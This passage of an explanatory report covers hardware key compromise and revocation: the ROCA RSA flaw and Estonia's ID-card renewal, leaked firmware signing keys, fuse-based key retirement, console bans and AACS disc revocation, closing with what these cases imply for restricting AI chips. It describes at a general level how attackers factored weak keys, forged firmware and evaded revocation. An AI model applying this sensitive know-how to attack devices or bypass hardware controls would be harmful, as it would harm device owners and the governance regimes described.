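Trying 2^254 values would still be impossible. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains how the researchers reduced the number. An algorithm by Don Coppersmith can recover all of p from partial information about it, equivalent to a quarter of the bits of N. Knowing p's remainder on division by M would give far more than that. An attacker can therefore replace M with a smaller number, M', that contains only some of its prime factors. The prime still has the same form:

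p = k'M' + (65537^a' mod M')

With a suitable M', a' has only about 2^34 (17 billion) possible values. The attacker runs Coppersmith's algorithm for each value until one works.

### How the public key reveals the flaw

If the chip makes q in the same way, with b in place of a, then:

N mod M = 65537^(a + b) mod M

The public modulus N therefore leaves only certain remainders when divided by the small primes in M. Powers of 65537 always leave 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. An ordinary N can leave any remainder from 1 to 10 for 11, and any from 1 to 36 for 37. It would match this pattern by chance one time in 5 for 11, one time in 12 for 37, and about one time in 60 for both. An accidental match for all the primes in M is extremely unlikely.

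Both owners and attackers can use this test to identify vulnerable keys. When a device attests, it normally sends its certificate, which contains the public key, so an attacker posing as a verifier could obtain the key and test it.

### What it cost to break a key

CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, from the research centre at Masaryk University that found the flaw, gives these estimates for 2017:

| Key length | Computing time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers |
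|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | About 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | About 97 days | $40–80 |
| 2,048 bits | About 141 years | $20,000–40,000 |
| 4,096 bits | Not practical | – |

These times are worst cases, and the average is half as long. An attacker can split the work among many processors, so 1,000 cores could break any vulnerable 2,048-bit key within 52 days. A longer key isn't always safer, because M grows in steps and some key lengths give the attacker more information about the key.

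Unlike the Debian flaw, ROCA left each key expensive to break. Breaking all of Estonia's roughly 750,000 vulnerable cards at $20,000 each would have cost $15 billion. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) points out that an attacker with their own computers could do it for less. Cybernetica estimates that the electricity to break one 2,048-bit key costs about $1,000, or $750 million for all the cards, not counting the computers. An attacker targeting one judge or doctor would need to break only one key.

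The researchers initially withheld their method, but *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) showed how quickly others could work it out from the limited announcement. Cybernetica reports that Bernstein's version of the attack was 5 to 25% faster. Computing has also become cheaper since 2017, so the prices in the table are probably higher than an attacker would pay today.

### Estonia renews its identity cards

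Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services, banks and health systems, and to sign documents. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017, but Estonia learned of it only on 30 August, from the researchers. RIA later acknowledged that the official channels for such warnings, including notification by vendors, had failed.

RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) and the agency's other notices give this timetable:

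- 30 August 2017: The researchers inform RIA.
- 5 September: RIA tells the public that the flaw may affect almost 750,000 cards. It has already restricted access to the database of the cards' public keys.
- 25 October: RIA releases renewal software for testing.
- 31 October: Mass renewal begins and immediately runs into technical problems.
- 3 November: At midnight, the police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards.
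- 31 March 2018: Renewal ends.
- 1 April: The police permanently revoke the certificates of the remaining cards, almost 300,000.

Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, estimated that replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, so the country needed to repair the ones people already had. By law, a card used for binding signatures had to generate its own keys, so the government couldn't generate sound RSA keys elsewhere and load them onto the cards. The chips also couldn't generate 3,072-bit RSA keys, but they supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw didn't affect. The renewal software made each card generate an elliptic-curve key and gave it a new certificate.

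Several parts of this solution already existed. Estonia had used its remote update system to correct badly coded certificates, and its mobile-phone identity service had moved to elliptic curves some years earlier. Even so, developers had to change the card software, the drivers and many of the services that accepted the cards. In late October, RIA's *E-services are preparing for ID-card updating* (2017) advised health workers not to renew yet because some of their systems didn't accept the new certificates.

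The update system wasn't built for so many cards. The Baltic Times' *Estonian Information System Authority advises not to rush with update of ID-card* reports a limit of 1,000 people at a time and 15,000 a day. At that rate, renewing 760,000 cards remotely would take 51 days, but the suspension came three days after mass renewal began. For the first weekend, the government gave priority to about 35,000 people who needed their cards for essential work, such as doctors and court officials, according to ID.ee (2017).

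By 22 December, Estonians had renewed about 268,000 cards at home and 84,000 at police service points, including temporary ones in shopping centres. RIA's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017) adds that about 1,200 cards became unusable during renewal and had to be exchanged. Estonians eventually renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those used electronically, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). Most of the others had not been used online for a year.

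Documents signed with the old keys kept their legal force. Estonia's binding signatures carry timestamps, so people could show they had signed before the flaw became public.

### Should Estonia have suspended the cards sooner?

The *Estonian eID article* (2017) by EDRi, a European digital rights group, criticises how the official advice changed. On 5 September, RIA said the risk was not enough to justify cancelling the cards. It still described them as safe on 16 October, less than three weeks before the government blocked them.

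The cards were equally flawed throughout, but more people knew how to exploit them once the researchers published their full method around the end of October. Suspending the cards in September would have protected them sooner, but honest users would have had no way to renew for almost two months. Although it seems wrong to call the cards safe, waiting for the renewal software seems reasonable because the attack cost thousands of dollars per card and few people knew about it.

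RIA knows of no case where someone exploited the flaw to misuse a card. EDRi replies that nobody can be certain. Someone who had computed a private key could have signed with it elsewhere, and the signature would have looked genuine.

### What owners of affected TPMs had to do

The flaw also affected TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. The computers' owners had no national agency to notify them or renew their keys. CRoCS advised them to generate a key on the device, run the test on it, and contact the vendor if the key failed. By the time of the announcement, major vendors including Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates or instructions.

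As with Debian, an update fixed how new keys were generated but did not repair existing ones. Owners still had to find every weak key their TPM had made, replace it, and get verifiers to accept the new one. If no update was available, CRoCS suggested switching to elliptic-curve keys, replacing the device, or generating an RSA key elsewhere and importing it.

Importing a private key works for encrypting email but not for attestation, which relies on the key never having been outside the chip. Login tokens that followed FIDO's U2F standard were unaffected because it allowed only elliptic-curve keys.

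### Preparing to replace every key

Revoking a whole population of keys shuts out honest users along with attackers, and sending the revocation list to every verifier within minutes only makes the outage start sooner. Estonia could act because it had a way to restore honest users' access. RIA also credits the country's ability to suspend certificates temporarily, whereas other countries had to revoke them.

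Devices and verifiers both need to support a second algorithm before an emergency. Switching to it helps only if the flaw is in the first algorithm or in how the device generates keys for it. ROCA was a flaw in how the chips generated RSA keys, and their random numbers were sound. If those numbers had been predictable, as they were on Debian, Estonia's new elliptic-curve keys would have been predictable too.

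The old key can't authenticate the new one, as with the camera whose identity key was stolen, so remote renewal needs another way to recognise the device. Identity card holders can prove who they are at a police counter, but in-person checks would be slow for chips in data centres around the world.

Spare renewal capacity is expensive because it normally sits idle. At Estonia's rate of 15,000 renewals a day, a manufacturer would need almost two years to renew the keys on 10 million devices. It could prepare a faster service, renew the most important devices first, or give users another way to authenticate in the meantime. Estonia has since taken more steps like these. Biometric Update reports that nearly 700,000 people in Estonia use an alternative called Smart-ID, and that the software on the identity cards can now be updated remotely.

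Manufacturers can catch some flaws before certifying a key by checking it against the Debian blacklist, testing it for ROCA's pattern and searching all their devices' keys for shared primes. Such tests can also reveal factory mistakes. CRoCS's *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (2020) describes how public keys alone showed that some Estonian cards held keys generated outside the chip, contrary to the design. But these tests find only known patterns. Infineon's library had passed official security certification, and its flaw went unnoticed for at least five years.

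Chips that derive their attestation keys from a root secret would be harder to recover. If a factory had written predictable root secrets into the fuses, an attacker could compute every key derived from them, whatever the algorithm or firmware version. Caliptra's field entropy would help only if someone also confirmed each chip's new key by a separate method.

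## What if the manufacturer's own signing key is compromised?

A thief who gets a manufacturer's firmware signing key can write firmware that every device of that type will run. This is a class break even if every device has its own attestation key.

The manufacturer signs firmware with a signing key and the device checks the signature, whereas in attestation the device signs and an outside verifier checks. The device needs only the public half of the firmware signing key, so nobody can get the private half by taking a chip apart. In the cases below, the keys leaked from companies' files or were exposed by mistakes in how companies used them.

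### How secure boot works

A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. To make this possible, the factory burns a hash of the manufacturer's public key into the chip's fuses. Caliptra, the security component for data-centre chips, starts its firmware as follows, simplified from the Open Compute Project's specification:

1. The firmware comes with a list of the manufacturer's public keys. The chip's permanent code hashes the list and compares the result with the fuses.
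2. It checks that the key used for this firmware is on the list and that no fuse marks it as retired.
3. It verifies the manufacturer's signature.
4. If the owner has also registered a key in the chip, it verifies the owner's signature.
5. It checks the firmware's security version number against a counter in the fuses.
6. It hashes the firmware and compares the result with the signed value.

If any check fails, the firmware doesn't start. The owner's signature protects an honest data centre, because a thief would need the data centre's key as well as the manufacturer's. It doesn't stop a dishonest owner who has obtained the manufacturer's key, since that owner can supply both signatures.

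AI chips have secure boot too. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips use it, according to NVIDIA engineer Hubbard (2026) in *gpu*, a proposed change to the Linux driver. A separate security processor authenticates the first piece of firmware, which then loads the rest, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

A stolen signing key can also undermine attestation, depending on how the chip derives its keys. AMD's server chips derive keys from firmware version numbers, so someone with AMD's signing key could label malicious firmware with the current version number and the chip would give that firmware the same secret as the genuine version. On a chip with DICE, the malicious firmware would get different keys and a certificate showing the wrong hash.

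### Retiring a signing key with fuses

Nobody can replace a hash in the fuses, so some chips leave the factory with several. Each hash has a fuse that retires it. *Revoke Secure Boot Keys on i.MX*, a guide to chips made by NXP, AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) and NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* give these numbers:

| Chip | Signing keys | Keys that can be retired |
|---|---|---|
| NXP i.MX with the HABv4 boot system | 4 | 3 |
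| NXP i.MX with the AHAB boot system | 4 | 4 |
| AMD Versal | 3 | 2 |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin | 3 | 2 |
| NVIDIA Jetson Thor | 16 | 15 |

The keys on these chips normally belong to the company that builds the chip into a product. Suppose such a company uses a chip with four keys, A to D, and can retire only A, B and C.

| Event | Retirement fuses | Keys the chip accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The chip leaves the factory | 0000 | A, B, C, D |
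| A leaks and the company retires it | 0001 | B, C, D |
| B leaks and the company retires it | 0011 | C, D |
| C leaks and the company retires it | 0111 | D |
| D leaks | 0111 | D |

Once the last key, D, leaks, the chip permanently accepts any firmware the thief signs with it. If the company could retire D too, the chip would no longer start.

To retire A, the company first sends out firmware signed with B. The device restarts with this firmware and only then burns A's fuse. If it burned the fuse while its firmware was still signed with A, it couldn't start again. The i.MX chips therefore allow a key's fuse to be burned only after the device has started with firmware signed with a different key. Jetson Thor keeps two copies of its startup software and won't retire a key that either copy still uses, so an owner who updates remotely has to run the update twice.

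The i.MX guide recommends two rounds of updates for devices already in customers' hands. The first installs firmware that is allowed to burn the fuse, and the second removes that permission. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the firmware could retire the good keys and disable the device.

A manufacturer that keeps its spare signing keys on the same server as the one in use can lose them all in one break-in. The Open Compute Project recommends creating one type of Caliptra signing key in several secure modules in different places. Caliptra can also require two manufacturer signatures made with different algorithms, so that breaking one algorithm isn't enough to forge firmware.

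AMD's Versal chips have a second level of keys so that the main keys are used less. The company can authorise a lower key with a main key, then sign everyday firmware with the lower key. It can retire lower keys 255 times, but main keys only twice.

### Counters that block old firmware

Old firmware with a known flaw may be signed with a key that is still good, so retiring a compromised key may not block it. An anti-rollback counter in the fuses stops a device from returning to such firmware, because the device refuses any firmware whose security version number is below the counter.

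The counter can't use ordinary binary numbers, because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would mean resetting a fuse. It instead records how many fuses have burned:

0001 = 1

0011 = 2

0111 = 3

1111 = 4

Four fuses can therefore count only to 4, and 32 fuses only to 32. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends storing each bit in three fuses and treating it as burned if any of the three is. This uses more fuses but still works if a fuse fails to burn.

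The Open Compute Project requires each of Caliptra's internal counters to be able to count to at least 64 and expects owners to raise them sparingly. A company can save fuses by raising the counter less often than the version number. For example, a device might run version 10 with its counter at 7, so the owner can still go back to versions 7 through 9.

When the counter reaches its maximum, the device keeps working and still rejects firmware with a lower number. But if the company later finds a flaw in firmware that carries the maximum number, the counter can't block that firmware.

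Raising the counter too early can also put a device out of service. Suppose version 12 raises the counter to 12 and then turns out to crash under heavy load. The owner can't return to version 11 and has to wait for a repaired release numbered at least 12. A second-hand buyer faces the same restriction, because selling the device doesn't reset its fuses.

A firmware version counter doesn't stop an attacker who has the signing key, because they can sign their own firmware with any version number. The manufacturer has to retire the key to stop them.

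### The owner who refuses the update

A fuse burns only when the device runs firmware that burns it. According to NVIDIA's documentation for Jetson Orin, each key remains active until an update revokes it. An owner who has a copy of key A and wants to run their own firmware can decline the update signed with B. Devices stored in a warehouse since before the leak also still accept A.

Even a device that installs the update may not burn the fuse immediately. NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting* describes a procedure in which the startup software first checks the voltage and temperature. If they are unsuitable, the device starts anyway and tries again at the next startup. This is sensible for an honest owner, whose device might otherwise be damaged or unavailable, but it means the company can't assume that every updated device has burned its fuse.

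Software updates can't change some fuses. On NVIDIA's DRIVE chips for vehicles, software can't raise the fuse counter that protects NVIDIA's own firmware, because NVIDIA sets it on the production line. Raising it therefore protects only chips that NVIDIA hasn't yet made.

Verifiers can partly make up for an owner's refusal to burn the fuse. Caliptra's permanent code records which manufacturer key authorised the firmware, the firmware's version number and the value of the fuse counter. It includes all three when calculating the first firmware key, as CHIPS Alliance specifies. If an owner starts a chip with firmware signed by the stolen key A, the firmware can't hide this, because the permanent code made the record before the firmware started. A verifier that no longer accepts A can then reject the chip.

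The chip can still compute, however, and its owner can leave out any restriction the manufacturer had put in the firmware. If the restriction were an expiring licence, the owner could bypass it without also stealing the authority's licence-signing key, unless a separate part of the hardware checked the licence.

### Sony's PlayStation keys

In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had repeatedly used the same random number when signing PlayStation 3 software. Each signature needed a fresh one, and the reuse let anyone calculate private signing keys from the signatures. Within days, the hacker George Hotz published a key for one of the console's early startup stages.

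Owners could then sign their own software, and the technique also made piracy easier. Sony switched to new keys in later firmware. It changed the earliest startup stages in later hardware, but couldn't replace them on consoles it had already sold. Sony could also ban modified consoles from its online network.

The reported PlayStation 5 leak is less certain and probably less serious. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* dates the publication of the console's startup keys to 31 December 2025 and describes the keys as validated. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* and TechSpot both call the leak alleged and cite The CyberSec Guru, so they add little independent confirmation.

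According to Tom's Hardware, the leaked PS5 keys would help people decrypt and analyse the console's startup software. Signing that software requires a different key, which the console doesn't need to contain. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* reports that the leak doesn't immediately let owners run unauthorised software, though it could help them find flaws that would. Sony can't change the leaked keys in existing consoles because they are part of the chip, but it could change them in chips it has yet to make.

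### MSI's Boot Guard keys

In 2023 the ransomware group Money Message broke into the computer maker MSI and demanded $4 million. MSI didn't pay, and the group began publishing the stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The data included firmware signing keys for 57 products and keys for Boot Guard, Intel's form of secure boot. Early reports counted 116 products with leaked Boot Guard keys, but Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) lists 166.

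Boot Guard uses a chain of two signed files. The chipset's fuses contain a hash of the computer maker's main public key, which verifies the first file. That file identifies the key that verifies the second file, which contains a hash of the first part of the firmware. With the leaked private keys, an attacker can sign modified firmware that passes every check, but they still have to get it onto the victim's computer.

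The firmware security vendor Binarly compared MSI's published firmware with earlier releases and found no sign that the intruders had added malicious code. But the leaks also affected other companies. Binarly found one key that could unlock powerful debugging functions on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller makers. It also found that Intel and Supermicro devices shared a Boot Guard key from an earlier leak, and suspects that Intel may generate keys for computer makers. Intel said that MSI had generated the MSI keys, according to DecryptedTech's *Intel investigating MSI data breach and private code signing key theft*.

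Manufacturers could not rotate the Boot Guard keys on existing computers. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, explain that old leaks still endanger current devices because nobody can change the hash in the fuses. They also report another leak in March 2025, when Binarly learned that a firmware update package from the computer maker Clevo contained private Boot Guard keys.

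AMD had a related problem that it could fix with updates. Google researchers could load their own microcode into AMD processors because AMD had used an example key printed in a US government standard. Matrosov and Pagani quote the researchers' finding that AMD kept using this key from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation.

### The test key in PKfail

Personal computers have another set of keys, which their makers store in rewritable memory instead of fuses. The standard for PC firmware, UEFI, defines four parts for its version of Secure Boot:

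- The **platform key** belongs to the computer maker and authorises changes to the key exchange keys.
- The **key exchange keys** (KEK) authorise changes to the two lists below.
- The **allowed list** (db) contains the certificates and hashes of programs that may start the computer.
- The **forbidden list** (dbx) contains those that may not, even if their signatures are valid.

Someone with the private platform key can install their own KEK, use it to add their own certificate to the allowed list, and then run malicious software before Windows starts. They first need control of the operating system or physical access to the computer.

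AMI, which writes firmware for computer makers, supplied test platform keys with the words "DO NOT TRUST" in their certificates. Many makers shipped them anyway. In January 2023 one of the private keys appeared in a public code repository, where it stayed until June. The key file was encrypted, but *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report that its password had only four characters.

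Binarly reported the problem in 2024 under the name PKfail. About 10% of the 80,000 firmware files in its collection, which spanned more than ten years, contained keys that weren't meant for real products. There were 22 such keys, one of which appeared in 483 products from six makers. Users then submitted 13,125 files to Binarly's free checking service, which found untrusted keys in 1,380 of them. TechSpot reports that the affected devices included voting machines, medical devices and cash machines.

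Rotation was possible in this case. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, advised owners to install new firmware, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing the platform key. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no vulnerable firmware in 2025. This is good evidence that makers stopped shipping the keys, but a survey of firmware files doesn't measure how many owners updated their older computers.

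### BlackLotus and the forbidden list

By late 2022, criminals were selling malware called BlackLotus, which installed an old Windows boot program with a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Even a fully patched computer would run the old program because it still had a valid Microsoft signature and wasn't yet on the forbidden list.

Microsoft released further protection in May 2023 but left the revocation off by default and planned to introduce it in stages. A sudden revocation would have stopped many installation discs, recovery drives and backups from starting because they contained the old boot programs, so administrators had to replace them first. The delay kept users from losing access to their computers, but it also gave attackers more time to use the old programs.

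Different versions of the list can also be in circulation. In July 2024 Microsoft published an update that blocked another set of unsafe boot programs. The industry group behind UEFI, which maintained the list for everyone else, didn't add the change to its version. Matrosov and Pagani report that devices relying on the group's list didn't receive the revocation for about six months, although the method of bypassing Secure Boot was public. The two lists now have a common source.

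### The 2026 certificate change

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011, and the first ones expired on 24 and 27 June 2026, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026). Nobody had stolen the keys, and Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes replacing the certificates as routine maintenance. But replacing them on so many computers also tested how well an industry could do it in an emergency.

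Microsoft issued replacement certificates in 2023 and installed them through Windows updates. It sent them automatically only to computers that had already shown enough signs of updating successfully. Some computers also needed new firmware from their makers. Computers without a supported version of Windows didn't qualify, including most that still ran Windows 10 without paid or extended support, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*.

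On 29 June, after the first two expiry dates had passed, Microsoft (2026) still described the rollout as under way. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*, the certificate for signing Windows boot programs remained valid until October, which gave Microsoft more time to sign and distribute new ones.

Computers that missed the deadline for the new certificates kept working. Microsoft (2026) had told users in February that these computers would start normally and still receive standard Windows updates. But Microsoft can no longer use the expired KEK certificate to sign additions to the forbidden list, so computers without its replacement may miss future revocations and keep accepting the flawed boot programs those revocations forbid.

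Expiry therefore had almost the opposite effect from the expiry of a short-lived web certificate, which stops a thief from using a stolen key. A PC still trusts boot programs signed under an expired certificate, and without the new KEK its owner can no longer find out which of them are unsafe.

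## Have bans and media revocation worked against owners who stay offline?

Makers of games consoles and film discs have been revoking devices against their owners' wishes since at least 2007. A ban has little effect on someone who only plays old games offline, but someone who wants to play online may have to buy another console. Disc players often have no internet connection, so the film industry put its revocations on the discs.

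### How a console ban works

A console can identify itself to its maker's network with its own private key and certificate, as a server chip does to a verifier. The maker's server can then refuse any console with a banned certificate. The maker runs the only verifier, so it doesn't have to wait for others to download a revocation list.

Nintendo's ban applies to the Switch 2 console, whoever uses it. The ban remains after a factory reset, according to BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles*, and switching to another account doesn't get around it, according to Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* (2026).

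The owner of a banned Switch 2 loses access to online play and Nintendo's online shop. They can't download their purchases again or install games from Game-Key Cards, which are cartridges that authorise a download instead of containing the game. Games that are already installed, or that come complete on a cartridge, still work offline. As more games require a download, a ban restricts the owner more, even if they never play against anyone online.

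### Microsoft's bans in 2009

In November 2009 Microsoft banned Xbox 360 consoles whose owners had modified them to play pirated games. Game Informer (2009) gave an unreliable estimate of 600,000 to 1 million. Microsoft told The Register only that it had removed "a small percentage" of more than 20 million Xbox Live members (*Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live*, 2009). In VentureBeat's *Microsoft’s Xbox Live chief on banning modders*, Marc Whitten, the head of Xbox Live, later denied that the number was a million. Chalk (2009), in *Microsoft Denies Banning a Million Users*, traced the claim to a single news report. A reader then found a similar figure in an earlier blog post, which attributed it to an anonymous call-centre worker.

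The bans came in the same week as a new Call of Duty game, which helped bring a record two million people onto the network at once. Owners who wanted to join them had a strong reason to replace a banned console. They could keep their player profiles but had to move them to a new Xbox 360 (Martin, 2009, *Microsoft will not apologise for Xbox bans*). Some sold their old machines, and GameSpot's *Xbox Live purged of up to 1 million users* reports 74 modified and banned consoles for sale on the San Francisco Bay Area edition of Craigslist.

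According to VentureBeat, more than two thirds of Xbox 360 owners used the network. Microsoft could not inspect the consoles of the rest, up to a third of owners, online or take away a service they weren't using. The bans penalized owners who combined piracy with online play, but there is no good evidence of how much they reduced piracy overall.

### Nintendo's bans and the innocent buyer

Nintendo began banning Switch 2 consoles within weeks of their release in June 2025. The makers of the MIG Flash, a cartridge that can hold copied games, had updated it to work on the new console, but it could run only games for the original Switch. Parreno (2026) reports in *Did Nintendo Ban Your Switch 2 This Weekend?* that nobody had yet modified the Switch 2 to run unauthorised software. The console's own security has probably done more than the bans to keep pirated Switch 2 games off it.

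A ban stays with a console when its owner sells it. Android Authority's *The secondhand Switch 2 market is already a minefield of bricked consoles* (2025) describes a buyer who saved $50 on a used Switch 2 and discovered during setup that Nintendo had banned it from going online. Walmart refunded the buyer, but TechRadar warns that someone who buys from a private seller on eBay may not get a refund. Without one, the buyer bears the loss instead of the person who broke the rules. A public service for checking serial numbers would help buyers, but a seller could still use a copying cartridge just before the sale and hand over the console before Nintendo noticed.

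Nintendo also banned people by mistake. From 5 September 2026, owners in Asia, Europe and the United States reported bans on consoles they had used only with legitimate games. One had bought a new console and new games from a large Japanese retailer and saw the ban error message two days later. A support agent blamed illegal software. Within days Nintendo began lifting the bans, and Notebookcheck reports that customer support attributed them to a server error. It is unclear how many people were affected, but at least 150 reported bans on one Chinese social network.

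Nintendo's *Error Codes* describes these bans as permanent, but the company could reverse them because they were entries in its own records. A burned fuse would have been harder to undo. The owners couldn't prove their innocence and had to wait for Nintendo to find its mistake.

### Encrypting a film for every player except the revoked ones

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the copy-protection system for Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, has to revoke players that may never go online. It also can't rely on a player to obey a revocation list, since a pirate could change the player's software to ignore the list.

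AACS uses broadcast encryption, in which a sender encrypts one message for a large audience and chooses who can read it. Each player has a set of secret device keys. Each disc carries a media key block, which contains several encrypted copies of a media key. A player that can decrypt one of the copies uses the media key to unlock the film. The licensing authority, AACS LA, revokes a player by making a new block with no copy that the player can decrypt. Changing the player's software doesn't undo the revocation, because the player still lacks the necessary key.

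The simplest block would have a separate entry for every permitted player, which would take up far too much space with millions of players. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001), reduced this with a method called subset difference. They arranged the players in a tree. With eight players, the groups are:

1–8

1–4, 5–8

1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8

Each entry in the block is for one group minus a smaller group or a single player inside it. For example, "1–4 minus 3" means players 1, 2 and 4.

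| Revoked players | Entries in the block | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–8 minus 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1–4 minus 3; 5–8 minus 8 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1–2 minus 1; 3–4 minus 3; 1–8 minus 1–4 | 3 |

The block needs at most 2r − 1 entries to revoke r players. It has at most one entry for each revoked player, and at most one more for each of the r − 1 places where the paths from revoked players to the top of the tree meet. When players 1 and 3 are revoked, their paths meet at group 1–4, so the block needs a third entry, for players 5 to 8.

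### How a player gets the right keys

Player 3 must be able to compute the key for every set that includes it, but not the key for "1–4 minus 3". To arrange this, the authority picks a random label for group 1–4 and uses a one-way function to compute a label for each half, and then one for each player. It derives the key for "1–4 minus 3" from player 3's label.

Player 3 receives the labels for players 1–2 and for player 4. From the first it can compute the labels for players 1 and 2, but not its own. Players 1 and 2 receive the label for players 3–4 and can compute player 3's label from it, while player 4 receives player 3's label directly. Only the three permitted players can therefore find the key.

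The authority repeats this for every group a player belongs to. With N players, each player stores this many labels:

½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1

A tree of eight players requires 7 labels per player. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) specifies 31-bit player numbers, enough for about 2.1 billion players. A full tree of that size would require 497 labels per player, or about 8 kB.

AACS LA gives an average of 1.28 entries per revoked player, at 21 bytes each. Revoking 10,000 scattered players would therefore take about 270 kB, or 420 kB in the worst case, regardless of how many players had been sold. Revoked players also can't regain access by pooling their keys, whereas the keys from 40 HDCP devices could be enough to reveal every other device's key.

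### The 2007 leaks

Hackers started publishing keys for individual films in about December 2006. Breaks of this kind were expected, and Schneier (2007), in *More AACS Cracking*, wrote that the interesting question was how well the two disc formats would recover. The main events were:

- **February 2007:** A member of the Doom9 internet forum extracted a processing key, which a player calculates from its device keys to decrypt an entry in the block. Because of a quirk in how AACS LA had chosen these keys, this one apparently opened every disc then on sale, according to Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.
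- **24 February:** Slashdot's *AACS Device Key Found* (2007) reported that another member had found a device key belonging to WinDVD 8, a program for playing discs on a computer.
- **April:** AACS LA announced that it had dealt with the leak and that makers of playing software would offer patches with new keys, according to a report that Fox News (2015) republished.
- **17 May:** SlySoft, a company based in Antigua, updated its copying program with a key from a different player. The program could then copy discs with the new block.
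- **22 May:** The first discs with the new block were due to go on sale.
- **29 May:** Someone published a new processing key. By the next day it was on more than 244,000 web pages, according to Boing Boing (2007).

The encryption worked as intended. Customers who got the new discs early confirmed that the leaked keys didn't open them. But AACS LA had taken 87 days to block the WinDVD key, and SlySoft had its replacement ready before the discs reached the shops. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explains that player manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice to update their products before AACS LA revoked their keys. Even without that rule, producing and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks.

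SlySoft had kept its key secret until AACS LA revoked the others. An attacker with several keys can release them one at a time, and each can work for months. If everyone had needed the key published on 29 May, a film released on 22 May would have been protected for a week. Films released between the leak and the next revocation would have had no protection.

AACS LA could find out which player's key SlySoft was using. A reader of Princeton CITP's article suggested making a test disc that only half of all players could read, trying the copying program on it, and then dividing the remaining players in half again. If the program used one stolen key, 31 tests would find the player among 2.1 billion. Naor and colleagues describe a more general method that also works against a program containing several players' keys. But testers need a copy of the program, so neither method can expose someone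 who uses a stolen key only at home.

### Old discs and honest owners

Revoking a key doesn't change the discs people already own. Each one still has its old block, so a stolen key still opens every disc it could open before. This can make AACS LA reluctant to revoke a key. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) considers an attacker who keeps a player's keys secret but publishes the keys to a few films each week. If AACS LA revokes the player, the attacker has no more reason to keep its keys secret and can publish them, which exposes every older disc. An attacker who understands this can publish the keys to few enough films to avoid a revocation.

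One reader replied that films earn most of their revenue in the first days and weeks after release, so AACS LA would still want to protect new films at the expense of old ones. By that reasoning, even a week's protection is worth something. The 2007 revocation fits this view, although the leaked processing key had already exposed the older discs.

Computers are an exception. A disc drive checks whether AACS LA has revoked the playing software it is connected to, and it stores the newest revocation list it has read from any disc. One new disc can therefore bring a revocation to a drive that has never been online, and the drive may then stop working with the revoked software, even for old discs. An owner can avoid this by never putting a newer disc in that drive.

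Revocation can also harm honest owners. Several players may share a set of device keys and, as with batch keys on phones, revoking the set stops them all from playing new discs until they get an update. Boing Boing pointed out the problem for someone whose player is on a boat or in a cottage without internet access. That person might be unable to watch a new film they had bought, while SlySoft's customers could copy it.

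The later version of AACS for ultra-high-definition discs had a secret design, but van Schaik and colleagues worked it out while attacking PowerDVD and published the first public description.

### What the owner still needs

The more an owner continues to need new things from whoever revokes the device, the more revocation hurts them. Online players need to connect to the company's servers every time they play, and film fans need new discs, but someone who is happy with the games or films they already have needs neither. For example, Sony could ban modified PlayStation 3 consoles from its network but couldn't stop them from running.

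The owner's loss also depends on whether they can get the same thing another way:

loss = the smaller of (value of what they still need, cost of getting it elsewhere)

Suppose online play is worth $500 to someone and a new console costs $300. A ban costs them $300, because they will buy the new console. An owner who never goes online loses nothing from a ban. If a pirate can buy a program with a fresh key for $50, revoking their player costs them at most $50, however much they want new films.

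Disc revocation reached offline players because their owners kept buying new discs, so staying offline is a good defence only for someone who can also do without new supplies. Revocation failed to stop the pirates mainly because they could get replacement keys quickly and with little effort.

### How a state differs from a console owner

Forum members and one small company kept up with the film industry in 2007, and a state has far greater resources than they did. It could pay specialists to extract keys from many machines and, like SlySoft, keep most of them in reserve.

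The law also constrains private owners more than it does governments. Companies can sue people who sell copying tools, and websites that shared film keys were vulnerable to legal threats. A private company can make legal action harder by choosing where it operates, as SlySoft did, but a government can make key extraction legal on its own territory and order local companies to help.

The value of the device matters too. A banned console costs a few hundred dollars to replace, and Microsoft could tolerate some pirates returning because each had bought another console. An AI chip costs much more, so its owner has reason to spend more on defeating a restriction. It can also go on training or running models in a closed building without new films, games or other players, so losing access to the manufacturer's network may hurt its owner much less than a ban hurts someone who bought a console to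 play online.

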